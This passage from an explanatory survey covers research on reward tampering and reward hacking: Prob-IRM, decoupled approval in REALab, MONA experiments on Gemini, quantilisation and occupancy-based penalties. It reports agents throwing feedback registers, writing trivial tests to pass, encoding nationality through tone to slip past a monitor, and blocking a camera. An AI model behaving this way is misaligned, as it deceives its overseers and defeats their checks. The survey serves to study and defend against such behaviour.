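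Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in the office grid and three in a continuous world where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. At the noisiest setting, a detection was right 80% of the time. In the main tests, only the detectors for the first required event were noisy. They compared Prob-IRM with a system that treats every detection as correct when it learns a reward machine, and with a neural network with memory but no reward machine.

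| Task, with noisy detectors | Prob-IRM | Detections taken as fact | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved | Much worse than without noise | Not reliably solved |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved | Much worse than without noise | Failed |
| Four places in order | Solved at 90%, weaker at 80% | Failed | Failed |
| Three colours in order | Solved | Much worse than without noise | Learned much more slowly |
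| Three colours, partly ordered | Solved | Worse than without noise | Solved more slowly |
| Four colours in order | Solved | Failed | Failed |

Prob-IRM generally performed almost as well as a system with a perfect handwritten machine, though in the office it took longer because it first had to learn the task. The second system's failure on four colours is little evidence about the effect of noise, since it also failed with perfect detectors. Parac and colleagues think it ran out of time because their training set-up gave it too many examples at once.

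Keeping probabilities also avoided having to choose a cut-off for accepting events, which is easy to get wrong. In a test where detections were 80% reliable, a version that accepted any event with a probability above 70% did well, but with the cut-off at 90% it rejected every event and learned nothing.

The system does worse on long tasks. With 80% reliable detections, it learned sequences of up to three places well, began to struggle at four, and did far worse at five. The chance of seeing an episode without errors shrinks with every extra stage. Learning the machine also took more computing, using under 1% of the running time on both coffee tasks but an average of 27% on the four-place task at the highest noise level.

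A harder test replaced the artificial detectors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. With these classifiers, both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine fell short of the best possible performance on the simple coffee task. This test is probably a better guide to real use, where a detector's mistakes vary from one event to another.

The agent could not tamper with a detector in any of these tests. Prob-IRM also relies on one signal that is never wrong, which shows at the end of an episode whether the agent succeeded, failed or did neither. For the car, somebody would have to check after every trip whether it had arrived. Prob-IRM uses this signal to correct its machine, which describes the task, but it keeps the detectors' error rates fixed. If an agent found a way to set off the office detector from elsewhere, the detector's readings could conflict with the signal and lead Prob-IRM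 to revise the machine when the fault was in the sensor model.

Parac and colleagues also describe a way for beliefs to rise without new evidence. Suppose the agent pushes against a wall and stays in the same cell while the coffee detector fires three times. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, because the system treats each reading as independent. If the readings share one cause, the belief should stay at 65%. The team found little practical effect in its experiments, but an agent rewarded for its beliefs could learn to inflate them this way on purpose.

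## Separating an action from the feedback on it

A reward based on beliefs works only if the agent has an accurate model of its own sensors. Another approach keeps the faulty signal but credits it to a different action. If the inflated score the gardening agent received under the bucket were a rating of some other action, such as watering the nearest plant, it would not reinforce going under the bucket.

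*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces *decoupled approval*, a training method based on this idea. The agent takes one action and asks a supervisor to rate a second action, which it draws independently from the same policy. It learns only from that rating.

### Asking about an action

The mathematical setting is the *corrupt feedback MDP*, which Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, developed from the corrupt reward MDP by letting the agent ask questions. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends a query k, to which the supervisor's true answer is δ(s, k). The action moves the world to a new state s′, and the agent receives the answer as

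c(s′, k, δ(s, k)),

where c is the corruption function. An action can therefore spoil the answer to a question asked in the same step. The agent's designer decides what kind of feedback to use, such as rewards or demonstrations.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences may become easier to predict and satisfy, which raises the ratings. The true reward here is how well the assistant satisfies the preferences the user had before it influenced them.

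In decoupled approval, each query is about an action, and the answer is *approval*, a number for how good that action would be in the present state, including its long-term consequences. Since approval already accounts for the future, the agent only has to favour the action with the highest approval now. It ignores any approval it might get later, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero. Researchers call this *myopic* optimisation.

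Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback about a randomly chosen state. Here the agent asks about its current state instead, so the supervisor doesn't have to evaluate states the agent never visits.

Uesato and colleagues compare their method with a simpler one, in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a rating before acting. An action can't corrupt a rating that the agent already has. But the supervisor has to respond before every step, which is impractical. With decoupling, the supervisor can respond later.

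### The algorithm and why the corruption cancels

The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and π(k | s) is the probability it gives to action k in state s. At each step, the policy-gradient version of the algorithm does the following:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and draw a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
3. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′.
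4. Receive the possibly corrupted approval of k, written d = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
5. Replace θ with θ + α × d × ∇log π(k | s).

In the last step, ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that moves the parameters to make k more likely. α scales the move, and higher approval makes it larger. If k always equaled a, this would be the ordinary policy-gradient algorithm applied to approval, so the only change is one extra random draw.

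The proof assumes that corruption adds some amount b(s′) to the answer, and that this amount depends on the new state but not on the question. The agent then receives δ(s, k) + b(s′). Leaving out α, its average update is

E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′) × ∇log π(k | s)].

The first term is exactly what the agent would learn from uncorrupted approval. In the second, b(s′) depends on the action taken and the gradient depends on the query. Because the agent drew them independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

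E[b(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The gradient of log π(k | s) averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy. This average is the sum over k of π(k | s) × ∇log π(k | s), which equals the sum of ∇π(k | s), and that sum is 0 because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out of the average update, however large it is. In ordinary learning, the action and the query are the same, so the average of corruption times gradient can't be split into two separate averages, and the bonus goes to the action that caused it.

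### An example with a button

Suppose the agent can do honest work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0. Pressing the button adds 5 to whatever rating the agent receives.

| Action taken | Rating received if it asks about work | Rating received if it asks about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary learner receives ratings only for the action it has just taken. Working is rated 1 and pressing is rated 5, so it learns to press.

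A decoupled learner that presses with probability p receives an average rating of 1 + 5p for work and 5p for pressing, so work rates 1 higher whatever p is.

The cancellation holds only on average. Suppose p is 50% and the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of working. The four cells of the table are then equally likely. If the agent works, asking about work moves the parameter by +0.5 and asking about pressing leaves it unchanged. If the agent presses, asking about work moves it by +3 and asking about pressing moves it by −2.5. The average is +0.25, the same as without the button, compared with −1 for the ordinary learner. But one update in four is a large step in the wrong direction, so the agent may need smaller steps and more data.

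The supervisor doesn't have to know what the button does to the ratings, only that pressing it isn't part of the job. Uesato and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because a supervisor is unlikely to recognise every form of tampering. But the agent has no particular reason to avoid the button, and would press it if that were also a reasonable way to do the job.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

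Independent draws are not enough for every algorithm. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. When Uesato and colleagues tried a decoupled version on almost the same problem, with a bonus of 10 instead of 5, the agent's estimates favoured the button on nearly every step.

This happens because the policy changes during training. While the button has the higher estimate, the agent mostly presses it and mostly asks about it, so inflated answers keep that estimate high. Whenever work has the higher estimate, the agent mostly works and asks about work, and the accurate answers bring that estimate back down. Although the action and the query are independent at each step, they tend to coincide over the whole of training.

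The remedy is to make each update larger in proportion to how unlikely the query was. In 98 of 100 runs from random starting estimates, the corrected agent preferred work on more than 80% of steps. Without the correction, the agent did so in 15 runs, and without decoupling, it did so in none.

### The REALab experiment

REALab, which DeepMind researchers built in 2020, is a simulated 3D world where feedback has a physical form. A *register* is a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The supervisor records a rating by moving one block, and the agent reads the rating from the distance. The agent can also push, carry or throw the blocks. Depending on which block it displaces, this falsifies either the next reading only or every later reading.

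In the main task, *Unlock Door*, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the number the supervisor wrote by more than 10. They trained most agents for about 100 million steps with two random seeds, and measured results over 5,000 episodes.

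| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval policy gradient, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline trained on uncorrupted reward | 6% | 14.8 |

A standard agent with an added penalty from a learned tampering detector tampered in 84% of episodes and had a return of 1.2.

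The baseline never learned from the registers, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into blocks by accident. The decoupled agent matched that rate. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12% with the correction and to 19% without it.

Most of the drop in the table, from 78% to 18%, occurred between the standard agent and the approval agent without decoupling. But those agents differed in more than one way. The approver was a neural network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted reward, so the approval agents had expert guidance, while the standard agent had to learn from a reward it could falsify. Only the drop from 18% to 6% isolates the effect of decoupling. The true returns of the two agents in that comparison differed by only 0.3, which is within the variation between seeds.

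The approval agent without decoupling collected apples until it came across a register, threw the register to get a high reading, and went back to collecting apples. It never went out of its way to tamper, because a myopic agent gives no weight to future chances to tamper. Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopia alone may be enough when every opportunity to tamper is far from the route the agent should take. They doubt this will hold for agents that choose high-level actions, because one instruction could start a long sequence of tampering.

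The difference between the two methods was clearer in a test on 1,000 small random problems, each with ten states and four actions. The test used corruptions larger than the rewards, and a run succeeded if the agent earned more than 80% of the approver's true return. Decoupled agents succeeded on all 1,000 problems, while approval agents without decoupling succeeded on 35% of them.

### When tampering favours some questions

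The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any method must make some assumption about corruption. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering shifts all ratings equally, but they think this is too strong for many real settings because some actions are *self-aggrandising*, meaning they raise only their own ratings. The personal assistant's game suggestions could be an example, since a user who is hooked on games may approve of more games without rating other suggestions any higher.

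Change the button so that pressing it adds 5 only to ratings of pressing. The average rating of pressing is then 5p, and the rating of work is always 1. The difference in favour of work is

1 − 5p.

The agent learns to press even less if it presses less than 20% of the time, and to press more if it is above that threshold. The outcome therefore depends on the agent's behaviour before training and the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 50, the threshold would be 2%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that guarantees are possible under weaker assumptions as long as self-aggrandising actions are rare enough. They think this may explain their results in REALab, where the assumption in the proof doesn't strictly hold.

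A button that *replaces* every rating with 5 is less harmful. Asking while pressing then provides no information, but asking while working is still informative, and the difference in favour of work is 1 − p. A bucket that made everything look perfect, whatever the agent asked about, would have the same effect. The agent would still learn the right thing, though slowly if it started out spending most of its time in the bucket.

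### What the approver has to know

The theory also assumes that the approver can foresee consequences well enough that the action it approves of most is the best one for true reward. In REALab, the approver had this foresight because it was trained on uncorrupted reward, which a designer worried about corruption doesn't have. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a good approver even when it can tamper with the channel that carries the approval, but it doesn't show how to get such an approver without uncorrupted reward.

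It also matters whether the approver recognises tampering. In a second REALab task, *Seek-Avoid*, the researchers trained the approver to disapprove of tampering. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard learning. Decoupling seems to be most useful when the approver doesn't notice tampering.

Rating an action that the agent didn't take may be harder for a person than for a network, because the person has to imagine what the action would have led to. People would also have to do this very often, although Uesato and colleagues note that other approval-based methods had learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

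In the garden, decoupled approval has the approver, rather than the agent, choose between the bucket and the sprinkler. The approver may be just as unsure, and a cautious one would give up the sprinkler. But a person can walk over and touch a tomato, and the bucket can't distort their answer in favor of the bucket over tending.

### MONA: approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took up the myopic half of this method and tested it on language models. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. MONA ignores the rewards expected later and trains the agent to maximise

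immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by way of steps that look useful to the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps, none of which earns the reward alone. Suppose the agent had to fetch a ladder before it could reach the bucket. Ordinary learning would pass some of the bucket's reward back to fetching the ladder. Under MONA, fetching the ladder earns only the value the overseer assigns to that step. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as the work on fake diamonds to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state and reward, but not any later ones.

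MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. The agent learns from ratings of the action it took, so it would still learn to press the button in the example above if the rating arrived after the press. The approval agent that threw registers in REALab was very similar to a MONA agent. Decoupling addresses this weakness but relies on the assumption about equal corruption.

The experiments gave MONA and ordinary learning the same rewards and varied only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

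In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests and a program that did little more than pass them. Its observed reward was high, but it did badly on a hidden set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower observed reward but did better on the hidden tests. The set-up was rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

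In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly by encoding the nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when they were Welsh. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA agent scored about 70%, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

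The last experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, is a gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. A fully myopic agent with good approval pushed in one box and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon over which the agent optimised, it began to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task without hacking. However, they could see which horizons led to hacking, and a designer in practice might not be able to.

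### Approval that lets the outcome back in

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not judging an action by its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested a seemingly reasonable approval signal that broke this condition. After the agent wrote its loan summary, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Training had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but it still had an incentive to cooperate with the copy. The researchers describe this use of a frozen model as conceptually related to decoupled approval.

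A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan says the problem arises when an overseer foresees that an action will lead to high reward but not that the reward will come from cheating. The overseer is safe if they don't foresee the reward, or if they foresee it and understand that it will come from cheating. Filan imagines a chemist's assistant that stumbles on a mildly intoxicating compound. The chemist predicts that they will end up pleased with it, and so approves of it now. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, agrees that the method would fail in this case. He thinks the case is unlikely because the overseer would have to be very good at predicting the future but unable to see that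 the path to it is bad.

An agent trained with MONA could also stumble into a multi-step hack in which each step happens to look good. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent might have its own goals and choose a step that commits its future selves to them. Training wouldn't reward this, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### The performance given up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval it receives equals the value of continuing optimally. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and often better, because it can choose the best of many first steps. But it can't learn a plan whose merit the overseer doesn't see. In the loan experiment, it therefore scored 70% instead of nearly 100%. This was the aim, since the extra 30 points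 came from forbidden information. If the hidden strategy had been a legitimate discovery, the agent would have lost the same performance for no benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues' example of such a discovery is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and they think MONA could hardly have learned it. Filan is less sure, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and in his experience people can often understand a computer's strange moves by looking about ten moves ahead. He proposes training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur-level player and measuring how far it surpasses its teacher. Lindner expects it could become significantly superhuman, because judging a move is easier than finding one. The experiment would measure how much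 performance is lost by using MONA, which the loan and coding tasks can't do because their rewards were deliberately flawed.

Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for agents that hack their rewards in ways overseers can no longer detect. For the systems of early 2025, they advised better monitoring instead.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the reliable approver with a learned one. In the original experiment's released data, which Heath used as a starting point, a neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. One trained with MONA never blocked it and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only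 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. The classifiers had also learned from labelled examples of hacking, whereas MONA is appealing because the overseer doesn't need to recognise hacking.

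## Limiting how hard the agent optimises observed reward

Cross-checks, belief-based rewards and decoupled approval all need something besides the ordinary reward signal, such as a second viewpoint, an accurate sensor model or a competent approver. A designer who has none of these can still stop the agent from maximising observed reward. The bucket, the shower and the lagoon all had higher observed rewards than the behaviour the designer wanted, so an agent that looks for the highest reward will find them. Letting the agent accept any good reward may prevent this.

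### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction f of the distribution. For example, a 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%. If f is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As f approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximiser limited to actions that the distribution includes.

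A quantiliser drops everything outside the top share and scales up the rest, so it is never more than 1/f times as likely as the base distribution to take a given action. Suppose the base distribution does an average amount of harm C that the score leaves out. The quantiliser's expected harm is then at most

C / f.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score.

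In the tomato garden, an "action" can be a whole episode. The counter shows 56 points for an episode spent under the bucket, but the true return is about 3, so the counter overstates it by about 53. Suppose human gardeners spend one episode in 1,000 this way and the counter is otherwise accurate. The bucket episodes have the highest observed returns, so a quantiliser that copies these gardeners does as follows:

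| Top share f | Chance of a bucket episode | Average overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 53 |

The designer doesn't have to know about the bucket, but does have to keep f well above the share of episodes that people spend under it. With f at 0.1, the agent copies the best tenth of the gardening and rarely uses the bucket.

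MIRI gives another reason to prefer a quantiliser to an agent told only to reach a good enough score. Such an agent might reach the score by building a maximiser. A quantiliser seldom would, as long as building maximisers is rare in the base distribution.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent makes a fresh random choice at every step. A 0.1-quantiliser can make each step up to ten times as likely, so an eight-step walk to the bucket could become 10⁸ times as likely. MIRI lists repeated decisions and heavy dependence on the base distribution among the method's weaknesses. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to whole decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilising is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

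### Quantilisers trained on human demonstrations

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilising gives the best guarantee when the observed reward can overstate performance by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If the overstatement is limited instead, either plain maximising or plain imitation gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

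Carey then tested the method on three tasks with misleading rewards:

- In Mountain Car, the agent earned reward for being far to the right, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a maximiser fell over.
- In Video Pinball, a maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there.

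The quantilisers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximisers on true performance in all three tasks. An agent that imitates every demonstration is a harder baseline, since it needs no reward signal. One quantiliser, with f = 0.01, did much better than this imitator in Hopper. But the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so the abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is overstated.

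Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. But the guarantee assumes that the agent knows the base distribution, and Carey had only a sample of 380 pinball games. The top 1% of those is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

### A regret bound when few states are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues adapted quantilisation to corrupt reward MDPs, where it needs no human demonstrations. Their agent explores until it has seen the reward in every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there.

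They bound its regret assuming a limited number of corrupt states and an easy environment, the same assumptions under which the Bayesian agent failed. Let x be the largest share of states that may be corrupt.

1. In an easy environment, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more.
2. In the worst case, every corrupt state reads above δ and is really worth 0. The chance of picking one is then at most x / (1 − δ).
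3. If the agent picks an uncorrupted state, it earns at least δ per step. Its expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ × (1 − x / (1 − δ)).
4. This is highest at δ = 1 − √x, where it equals (1 − √x)². Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √x)².

If 0.1% of states may be corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06. If 4% may be corrupt, the best threshold is 0.8 and the regret is at most 0.36.

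The bound is much less useful when corruption is common. In the garden with ten risky cells, two of them corrupt, it guarantees only that regret is below 0.69, whereas dividing time evenly among the cells limits regret to 0.45. An even split keeps regret below 0.5 in any easy environment, so the bound improves on that guarantee only when fewer than about 9% of states can be corrupt.

Picking at random helps in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues compare it to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is usually fast but very slow on certain orderings. Shuffling makes it unlikely that the algorithm gets one of those orderings. If corrupt states were scattered at random, a maximiser would seldom land on one and randomising would gain nothing. But a bucket has a high observed reward, so a maximiser goes straight to it.

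### When the agent can't stay in one state

A gardener has to walk between plants, so it would have to choose among policies rather than pick a good cell and stay there. Choosing at random among policies with high observed returns isn't safe, because they may all get their reward from the same place. An agent could spend half of each episode under the bucket and the other half in countless different ways, and all of those policies would score highly.

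The general version of the agent of Everitt and colleagues therefore looks at where each policy earns its observed reward. It selects policies that rely on separate sets of states, and favours those that draw on more states. A policy that earns reward in twenty places is unlikely to have found twenty buckets. The bound becomes

1 − δ × (1 − q / m),

where q is the maximum number of corrupt states and m is the number of states in all the sets together. This is often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time walking earns little in any one state, and δ then has to be close to zero. The agent would also have to estimate the value of every fixed policy, which makes it impractical. Everitt and colleagues offer it only as a theoretical construction.

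They also estimate how much observed reward an agent would have to give up in practice. In the boat race, an agent willing to lose about 20% of its score could choose from many ways of racing. In the tomato garden, the threshold would have to drop from 56 to about 15, a loss of 73% of the observed reward, for ordinary gardening to qualify.

### Why random actions don't protect the agent

Many standard algorithms already act at random some of the time. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. A *soft-max* agent gives every action a nonzero probability that rises exponentially with the action's estimated value.

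Everitt and colleagues give an example where neither ε-greedy nor soft-max action selection helps, however much randomness the agent uses. Suppose the agent has 100 actions. One leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward of 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The ε-greedy agent chooses the corrupt state when it acts greedily, and 99% of its random actions lead there too. The soft-max agent sees almost no difference in value between the actions, so it also ends up there about 99% of the time.

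A quantiliser that chooses between the two *states* goes to each half the time and earns about 0.5. This protection depends on randomising over states. A quantiliser whose base distribution gave all 100 *actions* equal weight would do as badly as the other two, because 99% of that distribution leads to the corrupt state.

### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four other tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. The agent could move or stay put. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps per run. The table gives the average true reward per step, and the last row shows what an agent would earn by choosing evenly among all the tiles with high observed reward.

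| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, soft-max | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four good tiles, the quantilisers earned about 70 to 80 times as much true reward as the Q-learning agent, while their observed reward was similar. Individual runs varied widely because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays there permanently.

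The regret bound of 0.36 doesn't apply to the grid, because the grid isn't an easy environment in the theorem's sense. That would require at least half the tiles to be worth 0.5 or more, and no grid had more than four such tiles out of 25. The agents' regret stayed within the bound anyway when there were four good tiles, but was far above it when there was only one.

The results with one good tile are also hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Empty tiles read 0.1 and the others at least 0.9, so all three thresholds allow the same tiles, and their results should differ only by chance. With one good tile, the agent should pick it half the time and earn about 0.45 on average. A result of 0.049 means it ended up on the good tile in roughly 5 runs out of 100, which would almost never happen if it chose between the two high tiles with equal probability. At the lowest threshold, the average *observed*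 reward was 0.838, although both high tiles read at least 0.9, so the agent must have spent time elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues don't explain any of this. The program may not have followed the published definition in that setting, and the figures for two and four good tiles are better evidence about quantilisation.

### Rewards that are right only in familiar situations

Another way to limit optimisation is to keep the agent near a *reference policy*, one already known to behave acceptably. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base this on an explanation of how designers choose bad rewards. A designer pictures typical behaviour and writes a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journey times, so average speed looks like a sensible reward for self-driving cars.

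They call an observed reward a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, a self-driving car learned to stop on the slip road onto the motorway. Cars on the motorway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the cars behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

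This definition avoids two problems with simpler ones. The negative of the true reward doesn't count as a proxy, so an agent that does badly by maximising it isn't reward hacking. A mediocre agent isn't reward hacking either if it does at least as well as the reference policy. The definition also allows the proxy and true rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches, which is where sources of corruption such as the bucket tend to be.

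### What staying close guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues measure closeness by where a policy spends its time. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The *chi-squared divergence*, D, between a new policy and the reference policy is the average, over the new policy's time, of

(new policy's share) / (reference policy's share) − 1.

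If the reference policy spends 1% of its time under the bucket and a new policy spends 10% there, D is about 0.8, provided the new policy divides the rest of its time in the same proportions as the reference policy. If the new policy spends all its time there, D is 99. If the reference policy never goes there, any visit by the new policy makes D infinite.

To derive the guarantee, rescale both rewards so that under the reference policy each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then splits into two parts:

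proxy = r × true reward + remainder.

The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − r². Now switch to the new policy, and let g be the rise in the average proxy reward. Part of g is r times the rise in true reward, and the rest is a rise in the remainder, which is worthless. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy with divergence D can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √D. The worthless part of g is therefore at most √((1 − r²)D), which gives

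true gain ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)D)) / r.

Suppose r = 0.8, D = 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. At most 0.6 standard deviations of that rise can occur without any gain in true reward, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations.

The same inequality applies to the proxy, so g cannot exceed √D. This limit keeps the guarantee small when the correlation is weak. At r = 0.5 and D = 1, even the largest possible proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of only 0.27.

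The designer can't maximise the true reward directly, but can maximise the right-hand side of the formula by training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √D. The penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker. If the best achievable value is zero, the agent keeps its existing policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen even when another policy would improve on both rewards, so although their method can guarantee no harm, it doesn't guarantee improvement.

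The designer also has to know r. For a reward function learned from data, they show that r is at least 1 − ε if the average squared error, on behaviour typical of the reference policy, is at most ε times the true reward's variance. Estimating that error requires reliable ratings of some of the reference policy's behaviour, but none of the new policy's.

### States visited and action probabilities

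Companies that train chatbots with human feedback commonly use a related penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' *action probabilities*. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for changing both what is compared and how the difference is measured.

Small differences in action probabilities can add up to a large difference in the states an agent reaches. In a simulated diabetes environment, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

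They also prove that no penalty in a very broad class based on action probabilities can rule out hacking in every environment. In their counterexample, the agent can move from a good state to a bad one, from which it can never return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy has a 1% chance of making that move at each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance. This one-percentage-point change raises the discounted time spent in the bad state by a third. As the discount factor approaches 1, the change in action probabilities shrinks towards zero, while the change in time spent in the bad state stays about as large.

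The KL divergence also gives only a weak penalty to behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. A chatbot trained with a KL penalty may therefore learn to produce text that its reference policy would almost never write.

For a chatbot that receives a prompt and gives one complete response, comparing policies by the states they visit is equivalent to comparing them by their action probabilities. The distinction matters for agents that act over many steps.

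### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence during training with a second neural network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The main agent loses reward for visiting states much more often than the reference policy would. The researchers call this method *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO).

They tested it in traffic, a pandemic simulation where the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, the diabetes patient, a chatbot and the tomato garden. The table shows median true reward over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

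| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
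| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agents hacked the proxy in all five environments. With the occupancy penalty, they avoided this and outperformed the reference policy in every environment. The penalty on action probabilities also prevented the worst outcomes, but it produced almost no gain in the pandemic environment and a slight loss in the diabetes one.

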